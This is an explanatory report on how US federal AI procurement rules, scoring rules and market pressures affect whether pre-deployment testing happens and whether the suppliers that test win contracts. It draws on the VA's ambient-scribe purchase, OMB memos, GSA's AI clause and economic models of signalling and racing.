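# How government purchasing and market pressure affect which AI developers win contracts, and what this does to testing

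## How governments buy AI and where testing can enter

Procurement is the process by which a public body chooses a supplier, signs a contract and oversees it. Governments depend on procurement for advanced AI because companies build nearly all of it. Industry produced close to 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a Stanford University figure cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). That report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, and it covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Only a few companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The terms on which a government buys help decide which of these companies gets the work and whether anyone carries out controlled pre-deployment testing, which means trying a model under set conditions and recording the results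 before putting it to real use.

US civilian agencies buy mainly under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rulebook for contracts, which the administration is now rewriting. For AI, they also follow a 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The memo applies to purchases that agencies have opened to bids since the end of September 2025, but not to the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

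### One purchase from start to finish

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) cares for more than 9 million veterans. Between 2023 and 2026 it bought an ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinician's note.

A purchase starts when the program staff who will use the product write down what they need. OMB wants them to work with specialists in contracts, cybersecurity, privacy and law, and to judge early whether the system will be "high-impact", roughly one whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) lists pre-deployment testing among the duties that follow from that label. No testing happens at this stage, but the wording determines what a later test can measure. In the Department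 of Veterans Affairs' *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ* (2025), a request for information from possible suppliers, officials asked for a draft note within two minutes of the appointment and for software that would work in rooms with poor wireless signals, both of which can be tested. The notice itself set no figure for the accuracy of the notes, though a longer draft work statement went with it. Maven, a Defense Department program that analyzes imagery for possible targets, shows the effect of leaving the need vague. Its officials told GAO that the department had first funded it without well-defined requirements, and that they could not then hold vendors to account for what they delivered.

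Market research comes next, and contracting and program staff share it. At VA it had begun two years before the request for information, with a competition called the AI Tech Sprint. The organizers told entrants that winners might receive contracts without further competition, for pilots meant "for test and evaluation in live VA environments", according to OrangeSlices AI's *VA Digital Health Office inks contract for AI-enabled COTS Scribe Solution*. In July 2024, VA announced that it would award such contracts to Abridge and Nuance, FedScoop reported. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* reports that Nuance never received a final contract and that another company, Knowtex, took its place. Abridge's contract was worth about $5.3 million. Because a good showing in the competition led straight to paid work, this was the stage of the purchase where a test could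 most affect the outcome. The pilots that followed involved real clinicians and patients, so any controlled testing before use had to come earlier.

VA also used the request for information to warn companies of an eligibility requirement, which a supplier must meet for its offer to be considered. The product had to be in use for patient care somewhere by the time the department invited offers. Even excellent test results would not have made up for a lack of hospital customers, and a developer with customers could have met the requirement without publishing any tests.

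The contracting officer, who has legal authority to bind the government, then issues the solicitation. This document sets out what the agency wants and how it will judge offers. HigherGov's *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ* (2026) records that VA issued its solicitation on 20 March 2026, open to all bidders, with offers due on 6 April. Govly, another contract-tracking service, lists a quantity of up to 4.7 million user-months, enough for about 78,000 users over five years, and a requirement to work with VA's older health record system from the first day and with its newer one later. Bidders had 17 days, which is very little time to set up a new trial, so they would have had to rely on evidence they already held. Because an agency must judge offers on the factors it announced, a test that the contracting officer left out of the solicitation can hardly decide the award.

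A panel of agency staff evaluates the offers, and a designated official chooses among them. OMB tells agencies to test what bidders propose as far as practicable. A test can be one of several factors. In a non-AI software purchase that a bidder protested to GAO, the agency had planned to judge quotations on five factors, including a case study, a written technical solution and an in-person demonstration. How much a demonstration counts relative to price depends on the scoring rule, the method the buyer uses to compare offers. Agencies do not always know what to look for. Staff on a VA project to automate parts of benefits claims told GAO that they had struggled to write useful evaluation factors because they lacked technical experts.

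VA made its awards in September 2026 under an indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity (IDIQ) contract, which fixes terms and a spending ceiling but no set amount of work. *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (Pennic, 2026) reports a ceiling of $775.72 million over five years, shared among all the winning vendors. A vendor with a seat on the contract makes a sale only when an individual medical center or regional network places an order, so a hospital that tries two AI scribes side by side can still move money from one to the other after the award.

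Before any AI system goes live, a responsible agency official must also grant it an authorization to operate, which is a security decision. VA had asked companies how ready they were to run in an environment that complies with FedRAMP, the federal program for vetting cloud services. A product that fails such checks cannot be used, however well it scored in the evaluation. But because the checks concern the protection of data and systems, a scribe that invents a symptom could still pass them.

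Once the system is running, contracting and program staff monitor it, but they can test it only as far as the contract allows. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, wrote a standard clause for its own AI contracts that took effect on 19 October 2026, too late for the VA award. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model and suspend its use at any time, and gives the contractor seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, recommends copying the clause's combination of notice of a model change, access to the new model, and testing by the buyer. That seems right, because a customer can't tell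 from notice alone whether the new model works.

At renewal, the program office and the contracting officer decide whether to continue. VA moved to a full contract after pilots that *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) describes as successful. The figures in Pennic's account of Abridge's pilot describe its reach (more than 75 medical centers, thousands of clinicians and over 28 languages). VA had earlier commissioned software to search veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, but retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because officials judged that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. GAO found the opposite at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), where staff knew that a model for assessing storm damage had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They did not document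 the problem, and the agency extended the vendor's contract for another 12 months.

### Routes to a sale

Many AI purchases skip some of these steps. The quickest common route is GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, catalogs of approved vendors with prices GSA has already negotiated. GSA has also made government-wide agreements with individual developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. These routes appeal to agencies because a new contract under the FAR can take two years to award, as senior VA officials told GAO. But the agency largely has to accept the existing terms. FEMA used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool that helped communities draft disaster plans, because a new contract would have come too late. Its officials then found that they could not require the vendor to carry out tests after the award.

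Agencies acquire some AI with even less deliberation. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that no one had asked for. Because no one had stated a need for a chatbot, there was no natural point at which to test it.

In a direct award, or sole-source contract, the agency negotiates with a single company. VA used direct awards for its pilots. The agency can still use a test to decide whether to go ahead, but it can use test results to choose a rival only if it compares companies before the award, as in the Tech Sprint.

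The Defense Department can also use an "other transaction agreement", a contract for research, prototypes and follow-on production that is largely outside the FAR. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. These agreements do not automatically include the usual protective clauses, so officials have to choose which protections to negotiate, including any right to test. GAO has warned that such agreements could reduce accountability and transparency. However, looser rules do not necessarily mean less testing. Maven's managers reported giving several vendors fairly small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger ones.

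Agencies also buy AI through resellers and other intermediaries. Abridge won its place on the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contract through a distribution partner. In an earlier notice, from May 2025, the VA had named Carahsoft, which resells software to government, alongside Abridge as an intended holder of a pilot contract. Cloud companies sell access to other firms' models on their own servers, and systems integrators build models into larger products. An agency may thus sign with a reseller, which buys from an application company, which rents a frontier model from a cloud provider. The model's developer then has no contract with the agency, even though the agency's staff use the model every day. To see the developer's test records, the agency has to ask through the prime contractor, the company it signed with.

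GSA has changed which companies its AI clause binds. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) observed in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft placed duties on developers and others who "may not be party to the prime contract". Industry objected, and Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote in a comment quoted by Will, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause follows that principle and binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. The prime contractor is responsible for the rest. According to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors and show that it has done so with their attestations and its own records. A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company and never handles the agency's data may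 therefore have no direct obligations to the agency.

### Three kinds of test

Developers test their own models before release. They have the most access, including to versions that never reach the public, and they can search for hazards that no single customer would think of, such as help with cyberattacks. They also choose the tests and decide which results to publish, and bad results could hurt their sales.

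An independent evaluator, separate from both the model's developer and its buyer, can run the same tests on rival models and check developers' claims about them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, does this kind of work on advanced models under agreements with developers. How much an evaluator can find out depends on the access and time it gets.

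A buyer runs an acceptance test, or has someone else run it, to decide whether to take or keep a product. The test can use the agency's own records, network and staff, and only a test under those conditions shows whether the product does the agency's job. It reveals little about dangers outside that job. It also requires skills that agencies are short of. Officials at all five agencies where GAO conducted interviews said they had a problem with limited access to data scientists, software engineers and similar experts.

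An agency still needs an acceptance test even when a product has done well on a general test. Suppose reviewers check 300 scribe notes and find no dangerous errors. The true error rate could still be about 1 percent, since at that rate the chance of 300 clean notes is 0.99 to the power of 300, or roughly 5 percent. Over a million notes, that rate would mean about 10,000 dangerous errors. This estimate also holds only if the 300 appointments resemble later ones. Notes from quiet consulting rooms in one hospital would not show how often errors occur in a VA clinic with a weak signal, a different record system and patients with different complaints. FEMA staff also expected their damage model to lose accuracy on images from regions unlike those in its training data.

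The model is also only part of what an agency buys. Officials who run some of the more sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said the quality of a vendor's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. If they are right, a test of the model alone misses most of what can go wrong. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, told the auditors that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the services vary so much.

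### Who asks for the test

A buyer demands a test by making the result a condition of eligibility, award or continued use. GSA did this for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to several companies' models. GSA officials said they were running reliability tests on the models before awarding multi-year contracts. Every candidate faces the same requirement, so agreeing to it doesn't put any of them at a competitive disadvantage.

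A supplier can insist on a test by refusing to deliver without one. Imagine a scribe company that won't switch on its software in a clinic until staff have compared several hundred drafts with recordings of the appointments, while a competitor offers to start on Monday. Only the cautious company bears the delay, and it benefits only if the buyer values the results. It may also have trouble enforcing its condition. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that GSA's clause, where it applies, takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service. A testing condition that appears only in a supplier's standard terms might therefore not apply if it conflicts with the clause.

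Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about a use restriction, a term that bars the customer from certain uses of a model however well it performs, and not about testing. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the dispute to a reported ultimatum that the company let the military use its model for "all lawful purposes", after which federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology. A supplier that insists on testing asks for evidence first, and may then let the customer use the model however it chooses.

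## When a supplier that tests wins or loses a bid

Testing takes time and money, and a supplier usually has to recover the money through its price. In a hypothetical competition for one AI contract, Supplier T tests its product before offering it and bids $12 million, while Supplier U skips the testing and bids $10 million. Each tells the agency that its product merits a quality score of 90 out of 100.

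The agency scores bids out of 100, with W points for price and the rest for quality. A bidder's price points are W × lowest price ÷ own price, so the cheapest bidder gets all W. A bidder's quality points are (100 − W) × quality ÷ 100. With W at 60, U gets 60 points for price and 36 for quality, or 96 in total. T gets 50 and 36, or 86 in total, and loses.

If the agency suspects that both companies are exaggerating and marks each down to 75, both lose six points and U still wins by ten. Doubt helps T only if the agency can tell the two products apart.

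### Claims that a buyer cannot check

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to show how hidden quality can drive good products off the market. Sellers know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average, so every car sells at the same price. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale. In the formal version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only cars of quality 1 or less are for sale. Their average quality is 0.5, so a buyer would pay only 0.75. Buyers would pay less than the asking price at every price, so no cars are sold, even though each one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

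The result depends on sellers knowing more than buyers, and on buyers having no way to check. Both are partly true of AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), expected buyers, including public institutions, to have great trouble judging the safety of complex models, and said developers may misjudge it too. So U may sincerely believe its 90 is accurate, and T can lose the contract without anyone lying. Unlike Akerlof's car buyers, an agency can also try an AI product before buying it, though a short trial can miss rare failures.

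Akerlof also treats the quality of each car as fixed, whereas an AI company decides how much to spend on quality. A company that cannot get paid for testing can therefore stay in the market and stop testing. The remedies Akerlof lists include guarantees, licensing and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. This should work better for frontier models than for used cars, because a handful of developers sell repeatedly to the same customers, but it works only for faults that customers notice and trace to the developer.

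T could instead try to prove its quality. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a costly credential is convincing. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, and it does not change anyone's productivity. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y\* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the credential if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2, and the credential then sorts the workers perfectly. It could not sort them if education cost everyone the same.

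By the same logic, a test report sets T apart only if U would find it harder to produce one. Hours of testing and long safety documents are about as hard for a careful company to produce as for a careless one. A pass mark on a test that bidders have not seen in advance is harder for the maker of a weak product to get, because it has to fix the product's faults first. Spence also found that useless requirements can persist. If employers assume that anyone without the credential is unproductive, everyone may acquire it, and employers never find out that it carries no information. A requirement that every bidder attach a safety statement could easily end up like this. An overly strict requirement is also wasteful, since raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 demands more of the productive workers and sorts them no better.

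Spence assumed that workers enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, which is not true of frontier developers. Education in his model also only signals ability, whereas a test can expose a fault that the developer then fixes. But the employers in his model eventually learn how productive their workers are and revise their beliefs. Agencies sometimes fail to do this, as when the Federal Emergency Management Agency extended a contract without documenting a weakness that its staff knew about.

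### How much the scoring rule gives for quality

Suppose the agency now tests both products before the award. It confirms T's 90 and finds that U's quality is 60.

| Points for price (W) | U's quality as scored | T's total | U's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90, claimed | 86 | 96 | U |
| 60 | 60, tested | 86 | 84 | T |
| 70 | 60, tested | 85.3 | 88 | U |
| 60 or 70, with a minimum quality of 70 | 60, tested | Only bidder left | Excluded | T |

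With W at 60, the test reverses the result, but with W at 70, the agency buys U's product even though it knows the product is much worse. The outcome changes at a W of about 64. T could also change its price. At a W of 60, it could have charged almost $12.5 million and still won, while at 70 it would have to bid below about $11.5 million to win.

A buyer may have good reason to put a weight of 70 on price. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, modelled government purchases in which firms bid on both price and quality. He found that a buyer who can commit to a scoring rule does best with one that rewards quality less than the buyer values it. Firms that can produce quality cheaply would otherwise keep more of the benefit as profit. A smaller reward pushes them to compete harder on price, though the buyer gives up some quality.

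In Che's model, however, the buyer gets the quality that the winner offered. An AI buyer that relies on suppliers' claims has no such assurance, and its scoring rule then rewards whoever claims the most. Che's result is also about what is best for the buyer, but poor quality can harm others. Askell and her co-authors point out that biased software for pretrial risk assessment is more likely to harm people accused of crimes than the institutions that buy it. An agency that reduces its reward for quality to save money may therefore make other people less safe.

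A minimum quality of 70 removes U under either weight, but only if the agency applies it to tested quality, because U's claimed 90 would pass. Minimums also have drawbacks. Once U is gone, T, as the only bidder left, gets every price point whether it bids $12 million or $20 million. A minimum also doesn't reward quality above it. If a supplier V with a tested quality of 70 bids $10 million, it beats T by 88 to 86 when W is 60. Asker and Cantillon (2008) showed in *Properties of scoring auctions* that scoring price and quality together serves a buyer better than setting a minimum quality and then choosing on price alone. Agencies therefore have reason to keep minimums for failures that no discount could excuse, and to score the rest.

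### A deadline that testing would miss

If the solicitation also requires a working system within 60 days of the award, and T refuses to switch its product on until it has spent 90 days testing it on the agency's own records, T is ineligible whatever its score. U then wins, unless the solicitation sets a minimum quality that U fails to meet. In that case both suppliers are out, and the agency has to reopen the competition or relax a condition. With a program office waiting for its software, the agency may well relax the minimum.

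The agency could instead deduct points for lateness. At one point a week, T's lead of 86 to 84 would be gone after two weeks. T needs more than four extra weeks, so it would lose the award because of a deduction that looks minor in a solicitation.

The delay hurts T only because U avoids it, so T would not be at a disadvantage if the agency ran the test on both products before the award. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem with new models, where a developer that delays a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

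### What a contractor can cut after winning

A good test result before the award does not guarantee good service afterwards. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled services whose quality a contract cannot fully specify. A contractor can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves it c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), without breaching the contract. The best level of effort for society is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, meaning the last dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the lost quality. The contractor doesn't bear that loss, so it continues until c′(e) = 1. Suppose it spends $50,000 finding a change that saves it $100,000 a year and costs the public $90,000 a year in worse service. Over one year the contractor gains $50,000, but society as a whole loses $40,000.

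The contractor also has too little reason to improve quality. It must negotiate a new price for any improvement, and in the model it gets only half of the gain.

Their main example is a detention center in New Jersey that a company called ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the contract by bidding well below a competitor, partly because it planned to pay its staff less. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire but still allowed ESMOR to employ people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR also broke the training requirements, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce them. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

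An AI contractor has similar opportunities. It might switch to a cheaper model, have fewer people check outputs, or stop retesting after updates, and none of these breaches the contract unless the contract covers it. Weak enforcement also affects who wins the bid. A company that expects to cut corners can bid lower than T, which has to include the cost of the testing it intends to do.

The paper compares contractors with public employees, but agencies can seldom build a frontier model themselves, so its discussion of weapons is more useful for AI. It argues that private supply is better for weapons because innovation matters a great deal and the buyer can limit the damage from cost-cutting by specifying performance requirements well. A repeatable acceptance test in an AI contract also limits that damage, at least for the qualities the test measures.

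Two of Hart and colleagues' assumptions need adjusting for AI. The first is that buyer and contractor can both see the quality of the service, even if neither can prove it to a court. Agencies often cannot see it, which makes the problem worse. The second is that buyer and contractor are largely stuck with each other. A contract shared among several vendors, like the one for AI scribes, avoids some of this. Hart and colleagues expected such competition to protect quality in schools, where they thought parents could judge it, but much less in health care, where patients often cannot tell that a hospital has skimped. An agency without technical staff is more like those patients.

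The company that bids may not have built the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model selling to several competing firms. In the model, competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, but the provider could still invest too little because it was not fully paid for the benefits its safety work created further down the supply chain. An agency can therefore reward a reseller for testing without giving the developer much reason to test.

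### When developers race

Developers also compete to build the next model first, and this affects how much testing they have done before any agency invites bids. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

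When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams therefore choose s = μ/(en), where the gain and loss are equal, or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

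More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when two such teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival can't be very cautious without risking its lead. This doesn't necessarily count against publishing test results, since the information in the model is about capability and the model contains no customer who could reward safety. Visibility can also help, because a firm can hardly match a rival's restraint if it can't observe it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, according to a summary in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

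Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race with one winner, in which safety only slows a team down. AI developers release one model after another, and several can hold government contracts at once, so the pressure to skimp on safety should be weaker than in that race, though it probably does not disappear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead. A supplier that has just lost a contract to a faster rival is in much the same position as the participants who were behind.

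Gan's model suggests that one cautious company can do little. In the model, three racing developers pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch that period to 69 months. If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan also leaves sales to customers out of the developers' payoffs, so the model cannot show whether large buyers could impose such a rule.

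Askell and her co-authors offer a way to think about that. They treat responsible development, including testing, as a choice between cooperating and defecting. A company cooperates if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where p is its estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. The payoffs are a if both test, b if it tests alone, c if only the rival tests, and d if neither does. Suppose a is 5, b is 0, c is 7 and d is 3. Both companies would rather live in a world where everyone tests, yet each does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does. Now suppose an agency penalizes untested products enough to cut c from 7 to 4. Testing becomes worthwhile for a company that is more than 75 percent sure its rival will test too. If the agency refuses to buy untested products at all, c and d both fall to 0, b rises because a company that tests alone has no competitor left,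 and trust no longer matters.

The companies can still compete over price and features, since they cooperate only on a minimum of care. The authors thought it most plausible that drug makers similarly avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces make unsafe products expensive for the firms selling them. They also acknowledged that the problem shrinks if being first brings little advantage, as some research on other industries suggests, but their analysis deliberately assumes the more pessimistic case.

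### Four conditions under which testing pays

Testing pays when the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the profit from the contract, exceeds the cost of the test. If a test costs $1.5 million and the contract would bring $3 million in profit before that cost, the test has to raise the chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points. If the same results count in five similar competitions, the test only has to raise the chance by more than 10 points in each. Results from a general test can be reused this way, but results from a trial on one agency's records mostly cannot.

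The increase depends first on visible results. T beats U when

(100 − W) × (T's quality − U's quality) ÷ 100 > W × (1 − U's price ÷ T's price).

The qualities here are the agency's scores, which may differ from the products' true qualities. If the agency scores both products at 90, the left side is zero and T cannot win at a higher price. T can publish its own test results, but it can't make U publish any.

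Quality must also carry enough weight. With W at 60, T needs a lead of more than 25 quality points to make up for its price, and with W at 70 it needs almost 39. T's lead in the test was 30 points, which is enough at 60 but not at 70. A minimum quality score can have the same effect as a higher weight on quality, as long as U scores below the minimum.

The schedule has to leave time for the test, and the 17-day window for the scribe contract barely did. An agency can solve this by announcing the test months ahead or by running it after receiving offers and before awarding the contract.

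Finally, rivals must face the same rule, which matters more when price carries more weight. T won with W at 60, even though U had spent nothing on testing, but lost with W at 70. If the agency requires every bidder to test at its own expense, and U's bid rises to $11 million, T wins by 91.2 to 88 with W still at 70. If U also uses its test to find and fix faults, and raises its quality to 90 while keeping its bid at $11 million, it beats T by 97 to 91.2. The agency then gets an equally good, tested product for $1 million less.

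## Testing requirements in the rules for buying AI

The US government tells most of its agencies to test AI products before buying them. Each agency decides how good the results must be and how much weight to give them relative to price, so a supplier that tests can win at one agency and lose at another under the same rules. Three OMB memos set the general policy. GSA's standard AI clause, in force since October 2026, adds rights that an agency can enforce against a supplier.

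### Testing before and after the award

OMB's memo on buying AI, M-25-22, covers testing at three stages. During market research, agencies should, where practicable, ask for demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use, including the particular features of their own networks. When comparing offers, they "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions". After the award, the contract must let them keep evaluating the system, for example every quarter or twice a year.

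Only the tests of offers and the earlier demonstrations can affect who wins. The duty to test offers is stronger than the advice on market research because it uses the word "must", but its qualifier leaves agencies a lot of room. An agency with a 17-day bidding window, no test data and no engineers could say in good faith that testing was not practicable, and the memo does not require it to record why. OMB also sets no minimum score, so an agency could find that one product makes far more errors and still buy it because it is cheaper. OMB had some reason to leave this open, since the memo covers everything from translation tools to fraud detection and no single test would suit them all. But it could have asked every agency that skips a test to write down its reasons.

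OMB is more specific about evaluations under the contract, for which agencies must use data they have defined themselves. The data should be as close as possible to what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Suppose an agency tests a letter-drafting tool on 400 past letters. If the vendor has seen them, it can adjust the tool until it handles those 400 well, and the agency then learns little from the score about how the tool will handle other letters. A vendor with a weak product cannot do this with letters it has never seen, so a hidden test works as a credential in Spence's sense. OMB placed this rule among the contract terms, so it mainly governs tests that follow an award. An agency may also use hidden data to test offers, and the results can change its choice of supplier only if it does.

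Vendors must also give agencies the access and time they need to complete an evaluation. An agency may let the vendor do the testing where that is most appropriate, but officials must monitor it closely and receive results detailed enough, if practicable, for someone else to verify or reproduce. Many agencies will probably choose this option, given the shortage of technical staff that GAO found. The contract must set out the vendor's own test procedures, and it cannot stop the agency from sharing those procedures or the results within the government. Good results at one agency can therefore help a vendor at the next, although OMB does not extend this right to sharing results with the public.

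The rules for new versions are much weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should "consider" requiring notice of new features, such as the chatbot that appeared unrequested in GSA's building-maintenance software. Because AI vendors often replace the model inside a product, an agency that follows only the mandatory parts of the memo could test one version thoroughly and then use a different one for most of the contract.

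In a footnote on vendor lock-in, a buyer's dependence on a supplier that would be too costly to replace, OMB lists practices that agencies can score when they compare offers. One is good documentation of a vendor's "testing scripts and protocols". The aim is to help a new vendor take over the work, but scoring this practice would also give a small advantage to a company with orderly test records.

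The memo applies to older contracts when agencies renew them. It does not apply to AI that an agency buys as part of a national security system. Federal law defines these as systems that are used for intelligence, making and breaking codes, or commanding forces or weapons, or that are otherwise critical to military or intelligence missions. The definition excludes systems for routine administration, such as payroll. So the Defense Department must follow the memo, including OMB's requirement to test offers, when it buys a chatbot for a personnel office, but not when it buys software that identifies targets, where an error could be most deadly. The military has its own testing rules.

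OMB also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. An agency must consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses besides AI. The memo doesn't cover an ordinary word processor that corrects grammar, but it probably covers one that an agency buys mainly for its AI features. The memo also exempts AI that a contractor uses in its own work when the government doesn't require it.

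### High-impact uses and waivers

OMB's firmest rule on controlled pre-deployment testing is in a companion memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo covers how agencies use AI, whether they buy it or build it. Its strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services, or for decisions that significantly affect critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

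Before using such a system, an agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world results and write an assessment of the system's impact. If the agency cannot see the model's code or data, it must still test the system, for example by querying the model and examining its answers, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and collecting the results. The second method, however, loses the advantage of a test that the vendor has not seen.

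M-25-22 requires contracts for high-impact uses to ensure compliance with these duties. When practicable, the solicitation must also disclose that a use is or may become high-impact, and for such uses the agency must tell vendors what documentation it will require. Bidders can then include the cost of this work in their prices.

An agency can avoid the testing duty by deciding that a use is not high-impact. With the medical scribes that VA bought, for example, a wrong drug dose in a draft note could harm a patient, but a clinician is supposed to read the note before anyone acts on it. Officials could argue either that the note is the main basis for later treatment or that the clinician's judgment is. The clinician's review may become less reliable over time, because people tend to check drafts less carefully once the drafts are usually right.

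The agency's chief AI officer can also waive the duty to test a particular system. The officer must find in writing that testing would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies report waivers to OMB and publish summaries. Small pilots can qualify for an exemption under separate conditions. Some waivers will be sensible, since an agency responding to a hurricane may do more harm by waiting for a test than by using an imperfect damage map.

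Waiving a testing requirement after the contract is awarded can be unfair to suppliers that budgeted for testing. In the earlier example, Supplier T bid $12 million because it planned to test, and Supplier U bid $10 million because it did not. If U wins a contract that requires testing, and the agency then waives the test because the program cannot wait, T has lost because it budgeted for a requirement that was not enforced. An agency that expects to grant a waiver could avoid this by announcing it in the solicitation.

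### The memo on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025 an executive order required agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). OMB implemented the order that December with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The two principles are that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and that it should be neutral and nonpartisan.

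Under the memo, suppliers mostly have to provide documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which is a developer's summary of how it built and tested a model. Agencies can ask for more detail, including the results of a developer's own evaluations. Factual accuracy is fairly easy to test when a question has a known answer, but neutrality is harder because people who disagree about politics will also disagree about which answers are neutral.

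### How GSA's clause changed

OMB's memos bind agencies, but suppliers owe only what the law and their contracts require. The rights in M-25-22 therefore have little force until a contract includes them. GSA's clause 552.239-7001 adds them to the contracts that GSA manages, which many other agencies use.

Holland & Knight (2026) report that a draft of the clause first circulated in January 2026. Most of the industry's attention came after GSA released a version on 6 March. GSA had planned to add the clause to its Federal Supply Schedule in Refresh 31, a periodic update of the schedule's terms. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA then postponed the clause to Refresh 32 and extended the comment period to 3 April.

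The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have limited contractors to American AI systems with no components that foreign entities had made or controlled. It would have required them to license the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of its supplier's discretionary policies. GSA proposed this soon after the government broke with Anthropic over the military's use of the company's models. A supplier that wanted to withhold a function until it had finished testing might have had trouble under this wording, since an agency could have called the delay a discretionary policy.

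GSA published a much-revised draft on 17 June. It withdrew the sweeping license, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains, and protected trade secrets from the documentation duties. The draft also required GSA to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. It replaced the ban on foreign models with a duty to use US models as much as possible, according to another Wiley alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the draft narrowed the clause to language models that process government data but extended it from schedule contracts to all GSA contracts.

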